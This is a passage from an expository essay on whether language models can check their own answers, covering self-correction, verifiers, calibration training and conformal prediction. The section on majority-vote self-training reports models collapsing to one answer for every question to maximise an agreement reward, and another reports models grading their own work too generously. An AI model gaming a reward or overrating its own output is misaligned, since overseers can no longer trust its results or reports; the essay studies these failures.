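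Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, much as a program can pass the addition test by always printing 0. They therefore recommend combining consistency with ordinary training on outside data or rewards. Calibration, one of their examples, still requires someone to find out which answers were right.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models that judge other models' answers for two kinds of consistency. A judge that prefers answer A to answer B should still prefer it when their order is reversed. If it also prefers B to C, it should prefer A to C. The researchers collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. When one model had written all six answers, so that they were similar in quality, even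 Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. People did no better, contradicting themselves on about a third of pairs in the complex tasks.

These failures are informative because judges that contradicted themselves less also tended to do better on tests with human-written answer keys. Across thirteen models, rankings by consistency correlated at about 0.8 with rankings by performance on one such test. But this finding is about existing models, which mostly try to pick the better answer. A judge that called every pair a tie would satisfy both relations perfectly but be useless.

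### Early attempts at self-correction

In 2023, several research groups reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising and revising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these gains depended on an answer key. In the earlier experiments, a model stopped revising once its answer matched the key, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. The table compares the results with and without the key.

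| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of self-correction | When an answer key decided when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Even the gains in the last column are weak evidence of the models' ability to criticise themselves. The common-sense questions have five options. Suppose a model gets 75.8% right at first, and picks another option at random each time the answer key shows that it was wrong. With two more tries among the four remaining options, it would find the right answer to half of the questions it missed. That would raise its accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

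Without the answer key, the models changed too many right answers. An accurate model has more right answers to spoil than errors to fix. GPT-4 initially got 191 of 200 mathematics problems right. If it had corrected all nine errors but spoiled 5% of its right answers, its score would have been slightly lower. Self-correction therefore requires a model to be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and a model that is usually right has to be better at this.

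Huang and colleagues also tested a method in which several copies of GPT-3.5 debate a problem. A debate with nine responses scored 83.0% on the mathematics test, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%. One published gain from self-correction arose because the request for criticism gave clearer instructions than the original question did. When the researchers put the clear instructions in the question, the first answers scored 81.8% and the revised ones 75.1%.

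Stechly and colleagues got similar results on problems whose solutions are easy to check. They had GPT-4 propose a solution, judge it and try again, for up to 15 rounds. Performance fell in almost every type of problem, largely because GPT-4 rejected many of its own correct solutions. When an ordinary program did the checking, performance rose substantially. Detailed criticism from the program added little. GPT-4 did nearly as well when the researchers repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer.

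Anyone who applied the rules step by step could easily check an answer to these problems. Stechly and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was doing something closer to retrieving similar text, in which case it would not benefit from checking being mathematically easier than solving. These experiments used models from 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so they are poor evidence about what current models can do.

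### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's own checking could improve its answers. A model gave 128 answers to each question, then rated each one, and the researchers kept only the answers with high ratings. They define the generation-verification gap as:

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

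Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, and after checking them it keeps 90% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. It keeps 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 73%, a gap of 13 points. If it kept 90% of both, the gap would be zero. A positive gap therefore requires the model to discriminate between right and wrong answers, but not to be calibrated.

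The table gives results for three Qwen-2 models of different sizes on trivia questions and small, four-by-four Sudoku puzzles.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

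On trivia, checking gave models of every size almost no improvement. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that lacks a fact has nothing to check its answer against. A task that is easy to check in principle can also be too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a finished Sudoku puzzle required only the ability to count to four, yet it helped only the largest model, which nearly tripled its accuracy, while the smaller ones gained nothing.

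The researchers also had models check each other's mathematics. Gaps were larger with stronger checkers and smaller with stronger solvers, whose mistakes were harder to spot. A model that improves at both solving and checking therefore doesn't necessarily get better at catching its own errors. Different ways of asking for a rating caught different mistakes. The largest Qwen-2 model gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points from each of three rating methods alone, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

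Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that checking can be easier than answering, even for isolated facts. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm the cure before they learned to name it. If training moved on to other subjects, they became unable to name it before they became unable to recognise it.

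The researchers found a similar pattern in leading models by asking about real events that writers had covered to different degrees. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, Alice is right, and the model judges each claim separately. The chance that it accepts Alice's score and rejects Bob's is:

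0.80 × 0.88 = 70%

It makes the opposite mistake only 2.4% of the time, and in the remaining cases it accepts both scores or neither. Luck explains part of the difference between answering and checking, because a guesser would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but would almost never guess a score correctly. Still, the model did far better than guessing.

This is consistent with the trivia results, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, while Song and colleagues had each model check its own. If GPT-5.4 could reject its own wrong scores as easily as Bob's, filtering would raise its accuracy on those games from 50% to about 87%. But a model produces a wrong answer because it rates that answer as likely, so its own errors are probably harder to reject, though Davidson and colleagues did not test this.

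In one study, models could accept outdated facts as readily as current ones. After being trained on one invented cure and then on a replacement, the models named only the new cure but confirmed both when asked. The new training text did not include a statement that the old cure was wrong. Leading models showed a weaker version of this problem with weekly music charts, where they were worst at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later. Longer reasoning did not improve the models' overall accuracy in checking facts.

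### Errors that models overlook in their own text

A model sometimes knows enough to correct an error and still leaves it alone. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested for this by putting the same wrong answer in two places. In one version, the user stated that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the statement appeared at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it. If a model corrects the user but not itself, the reason can't be that it doesn't know the answer. Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

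blind spot = 1 − (rate of correction in its own text / rate of correction in the user's text)

For example, a model that corrects 80% of users' errors and 28% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models not trained to reason at length. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Tsui traces this blind spot to the models' training data. Ordinary chatbot training data consists mostly of polished answers, and the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a change of mind. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Most reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Training one model on only 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though few of the examples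 were about mathematics and most of the test was. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% without any training.

The 64.5% figure is for errors that Tsui planted, and models may rarely make such errors themselves. In a separate test of errors that models had made and left uncorrected, they caught only 4% to 11% when the same errors came from a user. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest. The main tests also contain only wrong answers, so they don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, which was the problem with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

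Models can also grade their own work too generously. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 more often than any other score. High marks alone don't prove favouritism, because a model might mark everyone generously. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) compared models' ratings of their own summaries with their ratings of other summaries that people considered equally good. The models favoured their own, and the better they were at recognising their own writing, the more they favoured it.

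Familiarity may explain much of this. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models rated text more highly than people did when the models could easily predict it, whoever had written it. A model can usually predict its own text easily, including any mistake that comes from a false belief. The bias has limits. Davidson and colleagues mention earlier work in which models preferred a stronger model's answers to their own. But it gives a model another reason to approve its own errors, in addition to the ownership bias that raised models' stated confidence in answers presented as theirs.

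### Training a model on its own majority answers

Developers can use self-checking to train a model as well as to choose among its answers. In *TTRL* (2025), short for "test-time reinforcement learning", Zuo and colleagues had a model answer each mathematics problem many times. They treated the most common answer as correct, without using an answer key, and rewarded the model for giving it. This training more than doubled one model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition.

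A model can improve this way because its most common answer is often better than a typical single answer. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them, it answers correctly in 60% of its attempts. On the other 40, it gives one particular wrong answer in half of its attempts and the right answer in 20%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, the results are as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
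|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 44% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 60% | 60% |
| Average share of attempts that give the most common answer | 56% | 100% |
| Questions on which the model sometimes gives the right answer | 100 | 60 |

Training makes the model 16 percentage points more accurate, but agreement among its answers now overstates how likely they are to be right. Before training, agreement was 56%, close to the 60% accuracy of the most common answer. After training, its answers to each question always agree, yet it still gets 40 questions wrong. The model sometimes answered those questions correctly before training but no longer does, so even a better checker would have no correct answers to select.

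Real training can do more than this, because practice on some problems may help with others. Zuo and colleagues' model eventually did better than the majority vote of the model they had started with. But Song and colleagues found losses as well as gains when they repeatedly trained models on answers the models had approved. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, for large and small models alike. Training raised the chance of getting at least one right answer when they took only a few answers to each question, but lowered it when they took many, perhaps because the models had settled on wrong answers to some questions.

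Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, continued majority training for longer. At first, the models' answers improved, and so did the majority answers they learned from. Then performance suddenly collapsed. The reward depended only on agreement, and the models had learned an easier way to agree by giving the same final answer to every question. Such a model passes the test perfectly, like the program that always prints 0. The collapse therefore didn't show in the reward, and only a comparison with real answers could reveal it.

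### Trained verifiers and proof checkers

Majority training fails because the model's own answers determine what counts as right. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) adds outside judgement by training a separate model, called a verifier, to grade mathematical proofs. Experts graded a collection of proofs, and the verifier learned to predict their grades and identify faults. A further check tested whether the faults it reported were real.

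DeepSeek then trained a second model to write proofs, using the verifier's grades as the reward. That model also had to assess its own proofs, and it received a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for calling a flawed proof correct. As it improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on difficult new proofs and used the results to train the verifier further. DeepSeek reported that the system reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is much better than GPT-4's self-criticism in 2023, but the model had help learning to check itself, since the verifier's standards came originally from the experts' grades.

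A trained verifier can still be wrong, and its errors matter more on harder problems. Suppose it accepts 95% of valid proofs and 5% of invalid ones. If half of the proofs it sees are valid, 95% of those it accepts will be valid. If the problems are so hard that only 2% are valid, the share falls to:

0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 28%

A proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so nearly everything it accepts is valid, even when valid proofs are rare. Its result also doesn't depend on whether the writer is overconfident or comes from the same company as the checker. But the proof must be in a formal language, and someone has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question, because if a model translates the question wrongly, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

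### When changes of mind are predictable

Neither Lean nor an answer key can help with many questions, such as whether a war will end next year or whether a policy is fair. Looking at how a reasoner's opinions change may still reveal one kind of bad reasoning. A coherent forecaster must expect her changes of mind to cancel out on average, just like her errors, which Dawid treated as winnings in a fair game.

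Suppose a woman is 60% confident that the winter will be cold and is about to read a second forecast. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it will raise her confidence to 80%, and a 40% chance that it will lower it to 30%. Her expected confidence afterwards is:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

If the average had come to 70%, she would have had reason to be 70% confident before reading anything. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected future value, given what is known now, equals its current value. Roxanne's confidence in her fuel gauge was not a martingale, because she could have foreseen that ten days of readings would raise it, whatever the readings were.

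He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a test for language models. They record how strongly a model leans towards a claim before and after it reasons, then fit a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The Martingale Score, M, measures how much the change in a model's belief rises with its starting belief. Suppose beliefs that start at 20% tend to fall to 14%, those at 50% stay there, and those at 80% rise to 86%. The change rises by 6 points for every 30 points of starting belief, so M is 0.2. A positive score means that the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. The score can be calculated without knowing which claims are true.

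The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three types of question: forecasts of events, opinions posted on a debate forum, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. The models reasoned step by step under three sets of instructions, giving 54 combinations. The score was positive in 51 of these. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Each figure covers a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long argument. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. Oddly, all three negative scores came from models told to hold on to their first view.

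On forecasts, combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. When the Martingale Score was near zero, the models did slightly better than answering 50% to every question, and at about 0.04 they did worse. He and colleagues say they did not establish the same link for research papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves erratic.

Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the beliefs in these tests by reading each passage and rating how far it supported the claim. Its ratings may be inaccurate, though they agreed fairly well with those of two people and three other models. Random errors in its ratings of the starting beliefs would tend to make M negative, so they can't explain the positive scores, but a tendency to rate longer arguments as more confident could.

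Sound reasoning can also produce a positive score. A reasoner must expect her changes of mind to cancel out, but they will do so only if her starting beliefs are calibrated. Suppose a cautious person starts at 60% on claims that are true 80% of the time, and at 40% on claims that are true 20% of the time. As she examines good evidence, her beliefs will tend to move away from 50%, and her score will be positive although her reasoning is sound. But her accuracy would improve as she reasoned, whereas high scores on the forecasting questions went with poor accuracy. Entrenchment is therefore the more likely explanation for the forecasting scores. The debate forum had no right answers to check against, so excessive caution in the starting beliefs can't be ruled out there.

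A score of zero is not a sign of good judgement either, because someone who has made up her mind about everything and never changes it scores zero however often she is wrong.

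## How much outside feedback is enough?

A hundred independent checks are enough to estimate a reasoner's overall accuracy to within about six percentage points. Estimating her calibration at each level of confidence takes many more. The checks are evidence only about the kind of question she checked.

### What a hundred checks can show

Suppose an almanac reader picks 100 of her answers at random, compares them with the recorded weather and finds that 90 were right. Her true accuracy may not be exactly 90%, because another random hundred might have given 86 or 93. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, calculated so that it should contain her true accuracy in 95% of such samples.

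One good method, the Wilson interval, includes every accuracy that would put her result within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number of right answers. If she were 83% accurate, for example, she would expect 83 right answers with a standard deviation of about 3.8, so 90 would be just within range.

| Answers right | 95% interval for true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
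| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Going from 100 checks to 1,000 makes the interval only about three times narrower, because the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of checks.

A perfect result also leaves some doubt. If she were wrong 3% of the time, the chance of 100 right answers in a row would be:

0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8%

After 100 checks without a mistake, an error rate near 3% is still barely plausible. The highest plausible error rate after n such checks is about 3/n, so an agent would need about 3,000 of them to show that it is wrong less than once in 1,000 answers.

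The formula in most introductory textbooks is less dependable with few checks. For a measured accuracy a, it gives:

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

After 100 right answers out of 100, this interval has zero width, as if she could never be wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated tests of language models and found that, with 100 questions, 95% intervals of this type contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

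All these figures assume that the checks are independent, which a hundred questions about one unusual winter would not be.

### Why calibration takes more checks than accuracy

Suppose the reader's 100 answers are spread evenly over ten levels of confidence. She has only ten checks at each level. If nine of the ten answers she gave with 90% confidence were right, her true accuracy at that level could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. To know her accuracy at each level as precisely as her overall accuracy, she would need about 1,000 checks, and more if she rarely uses some levels.

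Small samples also make people look worse calibrated than they are. If a perfectly calibrated person checks ten answers she was 70% confident in, the share that are right will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average. Expected calibration error counts gaps in both directions as error, so chance gaps add up instead of cancelling.

She would need fewer checks if she used only two confidence levels, "sure" and "unsure", but she would lose any finer distinctions between her answers. She could also fit one simple correction to all her answers at once, as temperature scaling does with a single number. This also needs fewer checks, but it works only if the same correction suits every confidence level.

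### Becoming calibrated without understanding the weather

Dawid's coherent forecaster was certain that she would become calibrated, but Oakes showed that she would fail to under some possible sequences of weather. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a method that achieves calibration whatever the weather. Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that they received many rejections on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

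Their result holds even if an opponent controls the weather. He knows the forecaster's method and all the earlier forecasts and outcomes, but must choose each day's weather without knowing any random choice she makes that day. If she never chose at random, he could predict each forecast and choose the weather to defeat it, much as Oakes's rule did. No forecaster can therefore guarantee calibration in this game without randomising, as *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) notes.

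A later method of Foster's chooses at random between two neighbouring forecasts. A simple version works as follows. The forecaster keeps a running total for each level, which is the number of rainy days minus the number her forecasts implied. Suppose the total is +12 for days when she said 40% and −6 for days when she said 50%. She now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so that the two errors balance:

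1/3 × 12 = 2/3 × 6

Rain makes her record worse if she said 40% and better if she said 50%, and dry weather does the opposite. In both cases, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel when measured by the squares of the totals. Her opponent therefore can't make her total error grow as fast as the number of forecasts, so her average error shrinks.

Hart proves the result differently. If the forecaster knew how her opponent would choose the chance of rain, she could round that chance to the nearest level and be nearly calibrated. Because the game is finite and she can randomise, a theorem by John von Neumann implies that a single strategy will work against every opponent. With N evenly spaced levels, the proof guarantees an expected calibration error of at most 1/N after N³ days. The guaranteed limit is 10 percentage points after 1,000 days, 5 points after 8,000 days and 1 point after a million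 days. The number of days grows as N³ because she needs about N² days at each of the N levels.

Foster and Vohra's result shows that calibration requires feedback but not broad experience. Their forecaster has no theory of the weather and no information except a record of what happened after each forecast. But a calibrated forecaster can still predict poorly. If rainy and dry days strictly alternate, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict exactly which days will be rainy. A calibrated record alone therefore doesn't show that a forecaster understands the weather.

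The reader can do better by starting from a source that has some ability to tell cold winters from others. Hart mentions a method that guarantees a Brier score better than the source's by the amount that miscalibration adds to the source's score. If the reader's almanac gives higher probabilities to winters that turn out cold, but all its probabilities are too high, she can gradually correct them while keeping their useful ordering.

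### Turning past errors into a range

Conformal prediction uses a batch of checked cases to attach a range to a new prediction. Suppose a reader wants a range that has a 90% chance of containing tomorrow's temperature. She takes these steps:

1. She collects 99 past forecasts that played no part in building the forecasting method, and records how many degrees each was wrong by.
2. She sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and finds the 90th, which is, say, 6 degrees.
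3. She takes tomorrow's forecast, say 4°C, and adds and subtracts 6 degrees, which gives a range from −2°C to 10°C.

If tomorrow is like the past days, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when it is ranked by size with the 99 old errors. So there is a 90% chance that it will be no larger than the 90th smallest old error. This holds even if the forecasts are bad, but the range will be wider.

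The same idea works for multiple-choice questions. For each checked question, the reader records the probability that a model gave to the right answer. She then finds a cut-off that about 90% of these probabilities exceed, and on a new question she keeps every option whose probability is above it. The fewer of the four options that remain, the more the model has narrowed down the answer.

The formal guarantee, which *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) calls marginal coverage, is:

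Pr(the true answer is in the range) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the accepted risk that the range misses the true value, such as 10%. The guarantee holds for any number of checked cases, but a 90% range needs at least 9 to be useful, and a 99% range needs at least 99. With fewer, the range has to allow for an error of any size.

The guarantee is an average in two senses. It averages over the batches of past cases she might have collected, so an unlucky batch can give a range that is too narrow. With 99 past errors, a 90% range will usually contain the truth somewhere between 83% and 95% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that it also averages over different kinds of case. If one day in five is stormy, a range that is right on 98% of calm days and only 58% of stormy ones still averages 90%:

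0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%

A sailor deciding whether to go out in a storm needs to know how accurate her forecasts are in storms, which may differ from their overall accuracy. Similarly, a doctor's predicted range might be right for 95% of all patients but for far fewer of the oldest. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that nobody can guarantee exact coverage for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. Guarantees are possible for large groups chosen in advance. The sailor could keep separate records for stormy and calm days, but she would then need enough checked cases of each.

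The method's main assumption is that the new case resembles the old ones. If she collects her 99 errors in Oregon and moves to Florida, she loses the guarantee.

### Does trained calibration carry over to new subjects?

Weather forecasters show how well regular feedback can work for people. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared the chances of rain that US forecasters gave with how often it rained, and found a close match. These forecasters get the practice and prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein call for, but only on the weather, so their record isn't evidence that they would be calibrated about elections or illnesses.

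Researchers can test this question directly with language models. Training a model only to give right answers pushes it towards certainty, as Ma and colleagues proved. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had a model state its confidence c after each answer and rewarded it with:

reward = r − (c − r)²

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model's average reward is 0.20 if it gives its confidence as 100% and 0.36 if it gives 60%. When the confidence matches the chance of being right, the average reward is the square of that chance, so the model also gets a higher reward for finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

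This depends on the choice of penalty. If the researchers had used the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would have earned about −0.19 on average. It could have earned 0 instead by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on either mathematics or HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on familiar and unfamiliar types of question. The table shows its expected calibration error in percentage points.

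| Trained on | Reward | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (original model) | 53 | 40 |
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 37 | 46 |
| HotpotQA | Right answers and calibration | 3 | 21 |
| Mathematics | None (original model) | 39 | 45 |
| Mathematics | Right answers only | 26 | 49 |
| Mathematics | Right answers and calibration | 10 | 25 |

The calibration reward roughly halved the original model's calibration error on unfamiliar questions, whereas rewarding only right answers increased it. Confidence scores also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar questions, with AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.68 after training on HotpotQA and from 0.53 to 0.60 after training on mathematics. But the remaining error of more than 20 points is still large, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their models sometimes gave high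 confidence to several contradictory answers.

Later studies found the same partial transfer. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. Models rewarded only for right answers had calibration errors of 48 to 53 points on those subjects, while models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward had errors of 20 to 28 points. Having the models rate their reasoning as well as their answers reduced the errors to between 16 and 19 points.

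One reason for the remaining error may be that models try too few levels of confidence during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before this training began, three models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. A model can't learn that a low figure would earn a higher reward if it almost never states one. With Damani and colleagues' reward, a model trained on mathematics had an error of 14 points on mathematics and 31 on other subjects. When the researchers taught the model to use the whole range of confidence before the calibration training, its error on other subjects was between 17 and 19 points with each of the five calibration rewards they tested.

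A low calibration error in training can also be misleading. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several rewards and tested it on graduate-level science, trivia and obscure facts. Their own method has the model state its confidence twice. The target for the first statement, made before the model reasons, is the share of its attempts at the question that succeed. The target for the second, made after it answers, is whether that answer is right. The table again shows calibration error in percentage points.

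| Training | Mathematics | Science | Trivia | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 16 | 40 | 42 | 94 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 3 | 13 | 14 | 44 |
| Confidence stated before reasoning | 2 | 19 | 18 | 76 |
| Confidence stated before and after | 2 | 3 | 11 | 40 |

The model that gave its confidence only before reasoning seemed almost perfectly calibrated on mathematics, but its confidence there separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.51). Its accuracy and calibration errors are consistent with giving about 80% confidence on every question. That is close to its accuracy on mathematics (83%) but very far from its accuracy on obscure facts (5%). A reader who always states her average accuracy would make the same error after moving to a subject with a different average.

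On the obscure facts, Finlay and colleagues' method still had an error of 40 points, and the lowest error with any reward they tested was 37 points. Their method's error of 3 points on science is encouraging, but a version with seven billion parameters had an error of 9 points on science, so the result may not hold for other models.

Separate programs that estimate a model's confidence have had mixed results on new subjects. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that such a program, trained on mathematics, was still useful for factual questions. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), estimates drawn from a model's internal activity did not transfer consistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

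Variety in the training questions seems to help. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested estimators on GAIA, a set of difficult tasks for models that use tools. Estimators trained on a single area had errors of about 26 points, and one trained on a mixture of areas had the lowest error. Feedback on one subject can therefore be enough for calibration on that subject, but whether the calibration transfers to other subjects seems to depend partly on how varied the training questions are.

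### Combining a few checked answers with many unchecked ones

It is often practical to check only a few of the many answers available. The reader could not tell from how often the forecasters Ada, Ben and Cleo agreed whether they were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time or only 10%, 20% and 30%. Checking a few answers would settle this. If the reader initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, then checked two of Ada's answers and found both right, the odds would be 81 to 1 in favour of the higher figures.

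*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) applies a more general version of this idea to programs that sort cases into categories, such as toxic and harmless comments. The method looks for groups of cases that receive similar patterns of scores from several programs. The checked cases help to show which category each group corresponds to. The method then estimates how likely each unchecked case is to belong to each category, and uses these probabilities to estimate each program's accuracy and calibration.

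The researchers tested the method on hospital records, molecules, online comments and other text, with 20, 50 or 100 checked cases and 1,000 unchecked ones. Its error was about a fifth of that from using the checked cases alone, and less than half that of the next best method.

Mistakes that all the programs share can still go undetected. Suppose every program is confidently wrong about the same 3% of cases. The unchecked scores would make these cases look like clear successes, and 20 random checks would have a 54% chance of missing them all.

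The method also assumes that the checked and unchecked cases come from the same population, so the reported gains do not show that it would work on a new subject. Garg and colleagues' impossibility result explains why unchecked cases from a new subject are not enough, so somebody has to check a few answers there.

A few checked answers may be enough to catch a large failure. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to its answers about obscure facts, but only 5% of them are right. If ten answers are checked, the chance that at most one is right is 91%. If the model's confidence were accurate, that chance would be about four in a million. Ten checks can therefore show that the model's confidence is far too high on the new subject, but finding the right figure for each level of confidence would take hundreds more.
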